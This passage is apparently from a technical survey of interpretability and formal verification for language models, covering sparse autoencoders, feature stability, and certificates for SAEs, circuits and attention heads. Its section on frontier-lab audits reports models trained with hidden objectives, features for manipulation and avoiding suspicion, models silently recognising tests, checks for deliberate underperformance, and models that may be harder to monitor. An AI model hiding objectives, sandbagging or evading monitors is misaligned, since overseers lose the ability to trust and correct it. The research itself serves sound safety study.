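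A verification problem is decidable if some procedure always reaches the right answer given enough time. Verification is decidable for texts up to a maximum length, because the procedure can try them all. Without a length limit, decidability depends on the type of transformer. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Angluin, Chiang and Yang that simplified transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position recognise exactly the star-free languages. This class of text patterns includes "the word 'refund' appears somewhere after 'no'" but not "the word 'no' appears an even number of times".

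A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time, can recognise any such pattern. A model checker can search the automaton's states for a path to a forbidden result, as it does for the traffic lights. This search covers texts of every length. But today's language models spread their attention over many positions, so this result does not settle the question for them.

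### Replacing a transformer with a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want to extend this idea to ordinary attention. They use weighted automata, in which each move between states has a weight. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the weight of a text is the sum of the weights of all paths that produce it. For example, a one-state automaton might write "a" with probability 0.5, write "b" with probability 0.3 and stop with probability 0.2. It produces "ab" with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Algorithms already exist for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

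The conversion has three steps:

1. Rewrite the attention layer as a process that reads one token at a time. Attention divides one sum over the tokens by another, so two running totals are enough.
2. Make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, each up to a chosen length. Each entry is the model's output for the beginning and ending joined together.
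3. Find a small number of patterns from which the table can be rebuilt, at least approximately. Each pattern becomes one state of the automaton.

The method applies only to a transformer with a single attention layer. There, the running totals depend on the last token because it determines how much attention every other token receives, so the method can keep separate totals for each possible last token. In a second layer, the amount of attention depends on the whole text so far, so no finite list of totals covers every case.

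The table is also far too large for real vocabularies. With two letters and a maximum length of ten, it has 2,047 rows and about 4 million entries. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it has 2.5 billion rows and about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer. They suggest estimating the automaton from random samples or using regularities in the attention patterns to shrink the table, but it is an open question whether either would avoid the exponential growth.

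## Sparse features in language models

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look inside a language model for the meaningful variables that raw text lacks. But training an SAE always produces a list of features, even if the model's activations have no separate parts. Whether the features are real depends on how the model represents concepts and on which texts it processes.

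### The linear representation hypothesis

Work on SAEs usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents each concept by a direction in activation space and adds up the directions of the concepts that a text contains. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M, or f(x) = A z(x) for short

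Here x is a text, and f(x) is the list of d numbers the model uses to represent it. Each aᵢ is the direction of one concept, zᵢ(x) is the strength of that concept in the text, and M is the number of concepts. For a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal to win Wimbledon, the strengths for tennis, England and the two players would be positive, and nearly all the others would be zero.

Language has many more concepts than a model has dimensions, so the directions that represent them cannot all be perpendicular. Researchers call this overlap superposition. It works only if few concepts are active at once. Suppose activations had two numbers, and twelve concepts pointed in the directions of the hours on a clock face. If every text contained a single concept, the direction of the activation would identify it. But the directions for 12 and 4 o'clock add up to the one for 2 o'clock,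 so if texts could contain two concepts, nobody could tell that pair from the single concept at 2.

There is much more room in thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. For a fixed number of active concepts, the number of directions that can coexist without such confusion grows exponentially with d. Peng and colleagues therefore assume that at most K concepts are active in any text and that, for any two lists z and z′ with at most K active entries,

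‖Az − Az′‖ ≥ γ‖z − z′‖, for some fixed γ above 0

Different lists then always produce different activations, so the activation alone determines which concepts are present.

### Inputs that separate the features

Even if the hypothesis is true, the same activations might also be sums of a different set of directions. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any other set that reproduces every activation exactly and meets the condition above is less efficient. If such a set saves even one feature, it has to use at least 2K features at once for some texts. They call the features of the unique efficient set atomic.

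The proof requires that, for every choice of K features, there are texts that contain only those features, at so many different strengths that no finite number of flat slices through the space could hold them all. Real language can at best approximate this condition, so the theorem describes an idealised language. The largest SAE in the paper has 131,072 features with up to 128 active at a time, which allows more than 10⁴³⁹ combinations. Each combination would need infinitely many texts, but there are only finitely many texts up to any given length.

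Peng and colleagues illustrate why variety in the data matters with someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. A single invented word, "sidewalktree", would describe the view perfectly. To describe a tree on its own, this person would have to add a second word, "nosidewalk", whereas "tree" would be enough by itself. The invented vocabulary would also be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk". Varied scenes therefore favour the ordinary words, but if the tree and the sidewalk always appear together, the data provide no basis for separating them.

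The same could happen with a feature that matters for safety. If an SAE's training text contained lies only in works of fiction, the SAE might learn one feature for fictional lies. A monitor based on this feature could then miss a lie in a business email.

A practical SAE also has fewer features than the model has concepts. Peng and colleagues prove that it should still recover the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all but the m most common features. An SAE with m features recovers feature i if

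pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The theorem assumes that the SAE's error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible and that it uses the right K. It also rules out the sidewalk problem, by requiring that whenever one feature is active, any other is absent with at least some minimum probability. (Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves, used AI to prove the final theorems, and checked the results with the proof assistant Lean.)

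The guarantee is numerically weak. Suppose the second most common feature is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on. Even if C were only 1, the theorem would guarantee recovery of about 64 features for an SAE with 4,096 features and about 362 for one with 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. But the order of recovery is a safety concern, because a dangerous behaviour may be rare in the SAE's training text.

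### Recurring features in two embedding models

Researchers can test the theory without knowing the true features. If it is right, common features should reappear in every larger SAE, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the embeddings of 90 million texts.

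Two features counted as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.1, so chance alone would produce hardly any matches. The threshold is still generous, because at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

In SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features had a match in every larger SAE for one embedding model, and 69.4% did for the other. When Peng and colleagues instead compared the texts on which features were active, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data varies most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Similarity between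 the collections is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the SAE features matched.

In feature splitting, a general feature disappears from a larger SAE and several specific ones take its place. Peng and colleagues also predicted that the general feature should return once the SAE is large enough. The table follows a feature for words that begin with "a" and gives the share of words with each of four two-letter beginnings on which it was active.

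| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

They argue that the medium-sized SAE saves space by merging features. Suppose a model has separate directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for one of them learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three separately. The splitting in the table disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so the main cause may be too strict a limit on active features.

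These results support the theory for common features in embedding models. Models that write text produce a separate activation for every token in every layer. Peng and colleagues leave tests of the theory on those activations to future work.

### Different features from different random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, changing the seed should not change them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that its features should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

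Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random seed on one layer of GPT-2. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

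| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other SAEs with a match | at least 95% | at most 5% |
| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Automatic explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Most unstable features seem to concern details of spelling, capitals and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them had little effect on how well the SAE reconstructed the activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next token. This held even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable features' lower frequency.

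Together, however, the unstable features span nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they are not pure noise. Each SAE divides that region differently, just as two people can describe every point on a floor with different pairs of axes.

The difference between 30% and 75% may come partly from the models and layers. SAE size could also matter, since Paulo and Belrose's SAE had eight times as many features and probably included rarer ones. Training settings can have an even larger effect. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability rose with the amount of training text when 64 or 128 features were active at once, but stayed near zero with 256.

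The same paper describes a way to predict which features are stable without training a second SAE. A classifier that combines six measurements from a single training run gave a stable feature a higher score than an unstable one 87% of the time. Ranking features only by how often they are active gave the right order 61% of the time, so rarity alone is a poor guide to stability.

A convincing label does not show that a feature is stable, or even that it comes from the language model's training. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs can yield features with plausible automatic explanations even on language models with random weights. Training the SAE several times is a better check, and the repeated runs can also be used to improve the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often.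 After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE of the same size.

### Boundaries, curves and surfaces

Each type of SAE also assumes that concepts are arranged in a certain way. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the rule that determines when a feature is active. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true in a JumpReLU SAE, where the feature must also exceed a learned threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input, so whether one feature is active depends on how strong the others are.

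| Type | Concepts it can find | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | those that a flat boundary separates from all others | those that only a curved boundary separates |
| TopK | those that lie at different angles and need equally many features | those that need more or fewer features than the rest |

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed on artificial data and real activations that SAEs miss concepts that violate their assumptions. They also designed an SAE that allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different complexity, and it found concepts the others had missed. They don't expect any single design to be best for every model, because the right one depends on how the model arranges its concepts.

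For ReLU SAEs, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out exactly which concepts features can separate. They treat a concept as a set of inputs. Suppose a model places texts about cold, mild and hot weather in three clusters along a line:

- One feature can separate "hot", because a single cut divides hot from everything else.
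- "Mild" needs two features, one that excludes cold and one that excludes hot. A text is mild if both are active.
- No set of features that must all be active can pick out "extreme weather". Any such set that covers both cold and hot also covers the mild texts between them.

In general, several features together can separate a concept only if no other input lies between the inputs that belong to it. The theorem shows that suitable features could exist, but training might fail to find them.

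Some concepts may not have a direction of their own. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. The activations form curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. The days of the week form a loop. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions changed gradually too, which is evidence that the model uses this shape.

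An SAE can represent such a curve with a few features that span the space containing it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, so that some stretches have several overlapping features and no single feature reveals the shape. This would also explain some of the differences between seeds. One SAE might divide age at 10, 20 and 30, and another at 15, 25 and 35, and neither would be more correct. Strengthening one of these features could also push an activation off the curve, to a point that no text produces.

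Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atomic features. If "cold" fades while "warm" grows stronger, the sum of the two directions traces a path from one to the other. Small groups of their features reproduced the shapes for dates and colours. As SAEs become very large, atomic features should eventually stop splitting, while a curve without natural divisions can be split ever more finely. The 70% of features that persist up to the largest size are evidence that much of what is common in text is represented by atomic features, though the other 30% could be pieces of curves.

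### The number of levels in a video game

The richness condition concerns whether an observer can identify a model's features. The variety of the inputs may also affect whether the model forms clear features at all. Hilton and colleagues proposed this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), after studying a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over saws and enemies to reach a coin. Under their diversity hypothesis, interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training inputs are varied enough at that level.

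A program generates CoinRun's levels, varying the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game. Hilton and colleagues found a matching pattern in the network using non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also rewrites activations as a sum of parts. The third of five layers had clear features for coins, saws and enemies, but the features in the other layers were much harder to interpret.

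To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers, who were not told the number of levels, then judged how many of eight features in each network made sense. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
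| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The networks trained on few levels seem to have memorised them. In those trained on only 100 levels, the features responded to irrelevant background objects, apparently because these showed how much of the level was left. A background object that appears at only one point in the game is as good a clue as the coin, much as the tree and the sidewalk are interchangeable if they always appear together.

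The evidence is suggestive at best. The two judges' ratings for networks trained on 100 levels ranged from 4% to 53%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from other clues, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, it is encouraging for language models, which learn from extremely varied text, but less so for subjects that this text covers in only a few stereotyped ways.

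Hilton and colleagues also edited the network to ignore the feature for saws. It then lost 12.8% of levels to saws, up from 0.4%, so the feature had helped it avoid them. But when they made the saws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.2% of levels to them. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws. Removing a feature for dangerous knowledge from a language model may likewise leave some of that knowledge in place.

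### What a sample of text can support

An SAE is not guaranteed to be accurate on every input, because researchers train it to minimise its average error on a sample of text. Nothing limits its error on text outside the sample, and even within the sample, a low average allows large errors on individual texts. If the SAE failed completely on one text in a million, the average would hardly change.

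The labels have the same limitation. Researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between separating a concept within the available data and matching it throughout activation space. A feature can separate the known examples perfectly and still be active in large regions that contained no examples. An unfamiliar prompt may produce an activation in one of these regions, where the label would be a guess. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns average error on a particular distribution of texts.

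A method without guarantees can still be useful, but simpler methods have often done better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, with up to 1,024 labelled examples for each. The researchers chose one method per task from a set of candidates. After adding classifiers based on SAE features to the set, they chose these classifiers for 14 tasks. Overall performance fell slightly, so on those tasks the SAE classifiers must have done slightly worse on average than the methods they replaced.

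This is evidence against using an SAE to detect a known concept when there are plenty of labelled examples, but weaker evidence against using one to look for concepts nobody has thought to label.

### Audits at frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories mainly use SAEs for this kind of search. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model with a hidden objective and had it investigated by four teams that had not been told the objective. Their methods included SAEs, analysis of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. As in the board games, the organisers knew the right answer, so they could judge the methods by it. OpenAI has also used SAEs, and Bhalla and colleagues cite its 2025 work as a successful example of debugging models already in use.

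Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look for features active in them, such as features for distress or for recognising a test. They can then use these features to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the model arrived at its output.

Anthropic applied such methods to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The system card, which reports the model's safety tests, describes large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning. It also analyses the internal representations behind destructive actions, including features for "transgressive action". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, the SAE covered one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features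 had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists these analyses under the reliability of its alignment assessment, alongside a check for deliberate underperformance. The rest of the assessment relies largely on the model's behaviour in tests, in training and in use. Anthropic also reports that the model is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This makes methods that read activations more valuable, provided that they can find the relevant activations.

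Finding them is still difficult. Anthropic calls studying transcripts with SAEs "unwieldy" and reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or specific word choices. For example, if 64 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 32,000 activations to read.

As one remedy, Anthropic has tried averaging the activations over a whole reply and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave 64 in this example. In one test, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while those of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a reply 77% of the time. But when it had to match features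 to the right reply out of ten, its accuracy was 74% with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, because averaging removes detail. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that describes an activation in sentences instead of as a list of features. One copy of a language model learns to write the description, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from it. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its output.

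The descriptions are easier to read than thousands of feature strengths, but the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompts and using other interpretability techniques.

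## Formal checks on sparse features

An SAE with low average error can still have a large error on a particular sentence, so Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply formal verification to SAEs in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They construct a set that contains the activations from many versions of a sentence, then bound how far an SAE can deviate from the language model at any point in that set.

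They also test transcoders. Each layer of a language model moves information between tokens with attention, then passes each token's activation through a small feed-forward network. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream. An SAE is trained to reconstruct this total as a sum of a few features. A transcoder is trained to predict the feed-forward network's output from its input, also as a sum of a few features. It therefore describes one step of the model's computation, rather than what the model represents at one point, as an SAE does.

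### Features that change with the wording

Ladner and Althoff collected 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and picked one target word with many meanings from each sentence. They changed only the words before the target, because later words cannot affect the target's activations in these models. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. In the strongest change, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target word.

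The 20 strongest features at the target word before the change were compared with the 20 strongest after it. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with 10 features in common have an overlap of 10/30, or about 0.33.

| Model | Type | One synonym: average layer | One synonym: worst layer | Full paraphrase: average layer | Full paraphrase: worst layer |
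|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
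| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.05 means about two did. The transcoder is more stable on GPT-2, and the SAE is more stable on Gemma 2.

To get these figures, Ladner and Althoff ran the model on every version of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting activations and searched the box for the point that changed the features most. Because of the embedding gap, most points in such a box do not correspond to any sentence, so an ordinary synonym swap may change fewer features than the table shows.

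In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and counted how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. (This is Zhenting Huang, not the Huang who verified text classifiers under word substitution.) *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a language model writes new texts that resemble a feature's known examples.

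Features that were active at least half the time stayed active on 96% to 100% of paraphrases, though such features would often be active on unrelated text too. Rare features, active 0.5% to 5% of the time, stayed active on only 59% to 65% of paraphrases.

The SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features, and a rare feature is often only just above the cutoff. A slight change in wording can then let a competing feature displace it. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the average stability of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, although it improved reconstruction accuracy. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would therefore tend to select one with less stable rare features, which a monitor for a rare danger may depend on. Huang and colleagues regained 8.8 percentage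 points of stability with a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors.

### Bounding the error of an SAE

Stable features alone do not make an SAE accurate. One that activated the same 20 features on every input would have a perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the reconstruction error. They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if

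|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and that of the feed-forward network. A smaller δ means a closer match.

Suppose h is a single number between 0 and 2, and the SAE computes ReLU(h − 0.5) + 0.5. The reconstruction is exact for h ≥ 0.5, so a test at h = 1 finds no error. The error is largest at h = 0, where the SAE returns 0.5, so the smallest valid δ is 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats h and its reconstruction as unrelated and allows a difference of up to 2. Ladner and Althoff use zonotopes, which keep track of the shared input and give the exact answer in this example.

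For a real SAE, the smallest valid δ can only be narrowed to a range. A search for counterexamples gives a lower limit, because every error it finds is real. The verifier CORA tries to prove one value of δ after another, and the smallest value it proves is an upper limit.

The SAE for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, 32 times as many as the 768 numbers it reconstructs, which makes this check computationally demanding. But the SAE has only one layer of ReLU units between two linear steps, so the verifier can merge its linear approximation of all three into a single 768 × 768 matrix and avoid building a set with 24,576 dimensions. A typical check of one sentence at one layer of GPT-2 took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

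The verified gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2. In layer 1, the SAE's error was typically below 1, but rewording a sentence could change the model's own activations by about as much. Both limits rose in later layers, so a loose verifier does not fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features in those layers still allow meaningful interpretations. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation and not just their input. The SAEs for the other four models also became less accurate with depth. However, δ is an absolute error, so if the activations or the boxes around them also grow with depth, a higher δ does not necessarily mean that the SAE is worse in relative terms.

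Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found the opposite trend in Llama-3-8B with a different measure. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. Loss rose from 5.3 bits per token to 15.7 with the reconstruction at layer 4, but only to 6.2 at layer 30. The most likely next token stayed the same for less than 1% of tokens at layer 4 and for 67% at layer 30. They attribute this to the SAEs reconstructing later layers better and to the layers that follow amplifying the error less. In GPT-2, the choice of layer made much less difference.

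The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a late error can be large in one coordinate and still have little effect on the next word. Their certificates are also very different. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use the reconstruction and random samples to calculate a statistical upper limit on the model's average loss. They call the limit informative if it is below 17 bits, the loss from assigning every token equal probability. This threshold is easy to meet. With enough samples, layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction preserves the top prediction for only 36% of tokens.

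### Retraining for tighter bounds

As with image classifiers, developers can include the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. The verified upper limit on δ fell by about 90%. The average number of active features on an unaltered sentence fell from 74 to 14, which shortens the description, but the SAE reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less accurately.

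The remaining limit is large, with a median of about 50 per coordinate. The benefit also depends on the size of the input set. The table gives the median limit when every box has the same radius in all 768 directions.

| Radius of the box | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the limit almost three times worse for the smallest boxes. It improved the limit for the largest boxes, but that limit is still far too high to be useful.

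The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the strongest 20. It calculates the lowest and highest value of every feature within the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. With a list of two, suppose feature A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6 and C from 2 to 4. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B might drop out.

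Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 features were certain to stay, because many others could compete with them. With the original SAE, an average of 8,433 features could become active somewhere in the box, and retraining reduced this only to 5,569. The true number of stable features may be higher, because the method assumes that all the competitors can reach their highest values at once, which may never happen.

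### Why changed features need not mean a bad SAE

The model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word swaps. If a swap changes what the model computes, an accurate SAE should show different features. Some swaps may also change the meaning, since "clever" can replace "bright" in a sentence about a student but not in one about a lamp.

Ladner and Althoff argue that the retrained SAE is much closer to the model, so the remaining instability probably comes from the model itself. This is plausible, but a limit of 50 per coordinate leaves plenty of room for errors in the SAE. Comparing the features only on swaps that left the model's output unchanged would be a better test, but an imperfect one, because a model can reach the same output in different ways.

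Ladner and Althoff also started their proofs from activations rather than from the text, drawing a new box at each layer around the activations of the sentences they had run. They did this because an end-to-end guarantee would have to follow a set containing the embeddings of all the allowed synonyms through every layer, and with current verifiers that set soon becomes too loose to be useful. A wording they had not run could produce an activation outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

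One proposal is to connect the layers by proving that each one maps its box into the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this, and enlarging them would loosen the bounds, as the table of radii shows. Even a complete chain of such proofs would not check the features' labels, because δ depends only on how closely the features sum to the model's activations.

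### Certificates for circuits, attention heads and layers

Other researchers certify different kinds of explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies that a circuit agrees with its model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies the behaviour of attention heads, and *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies copies of whole layers. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a circuit search would select the same parts if its examples were slightly different. The certificates differ most in the cases they cover.

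| Source | What the certificate concerns | Cases covered | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and Althoff | error of an SAE or transcoder at one layer | every point in a box around sampled activations | Gemma 2 2B |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | difference between a circuit's output and the model's | every image in small regions around given images | none (small image networks) |
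| Zhang and colleagues | where an attention head directs its attention | every tiny shift of one text's embeddings | GPT-2 medium |
| Andric | error of a copied layer | a fixed list of prompts | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Anani and colleagues | which parts belong to a circuit | every set of examples within a few edits of the original | GPT-2 small |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | average prediction loss | random texts from one source | Llama-3-8B |

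*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies a circuit by placing a copy of it next to the full model and feeding both the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a given region. Circuits checked only on sample images passed this test in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier always passed and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for a circuit checked only on samples.

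The paper also explains why it is hard to tell whether a circuit is as small as possible. Suppose a circuit has three parts, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. Each value is 0 or 1, and the circuit returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any single part changes the output for some inputs, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. A search that removes one part at a time would therefore keep all three parts, even though the one that computes x₂ is enough.

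Zhen Zhang and colleagues certify, for example, that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. Unlike plain intervals, their method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The first two ranges both include 0.5, so the intervals alone don't rule out a tie. But since the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3 and therefore always smaller than the first.

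They applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had both identified as detecting repeated tokens. With embedding shifts of up to 0.0005, one head's main target was provably stable on all 60 test prompts and the other's on only one. Ordinary inspection already reveals part of this difference, although Zhang and colleagues present it as invisible to such inspection. On the unaltered prompts, the more stable head showed the expected pattern all 60 times and the less stable head only 36 times.

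The certified shifts are also far smaller than the shift from one word to another. Their radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For deeper layers, the method estimates part of the error from samples and enlarges it by a safety factor, so those results are not strict proofs.

Stable attention is not always desirable either. In a toy model with two heads, Zhang and colleagues found that the head with more stable attention was less useful, because the task required attention to change with the input. Across 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when they used the certificates to choose which head to remove, compared with 78.5% when they used a standard gradient-based method.

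Andric's BlockCert checks a model only on recorded activations, not over continuous regions. It copies a layer's weights into a standard format, runs the copy on those activations and stores the errors in a certificate, a file that anyone can recheck. A version of the language model TinyLlama assembled from such copies predicted ten test prompts, 251 tokens in total, almost exactly as well as the original. This is unsurprising because the weights are the same. Andric states that the certificates guarantee nothing about other prompts.

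A theorem in the same paper combines the error limits of single layers into a bound for the whole model, but only if each layer's limit holds for every input. The bound is also too loose to be useful. For five of TinyLlama's 22 layers, Andric calculated how much each could magnify an error, and the factors range from 160,000 to 600,000. The last four of these layers alone would allow an error of 0.002 in the first of the five to grow to about 6 × 10¹⁸, while the largest error observed anywhere was about 2.

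Another weakness is that replacing a few examples can change the circuit that a search finds. To address this, Anani and colleagues run the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that nearly every run selects. Much as in randomized smoothing, a theorem guarantees with 99.9% confidence that these parts would stay in the circuit after a limited number of additions, deletions or replacements. On GPT-2, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer connections. With the default settings for image networks, the guarantee covers a change to only one example, though larger collections allow up to 59. The guarantee does not limit how far the circuit's output can differ from the model's on a new input.

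## Bounding a language model's responses to a prompt

A certificate for a feature or a circuit does not limit what a language model will write. There are far too many possible prompts to check the response to each one, but a verifier can fix one prompt, so that the set X has a single member. Even one prompt can lead to an enormous number of responses, because the model gives every possible next token a probability, a program picks one at random using those probabilities, and the process repeats until the model ends the response. The verifier therefore has to bound the probability that the response is acceptable.

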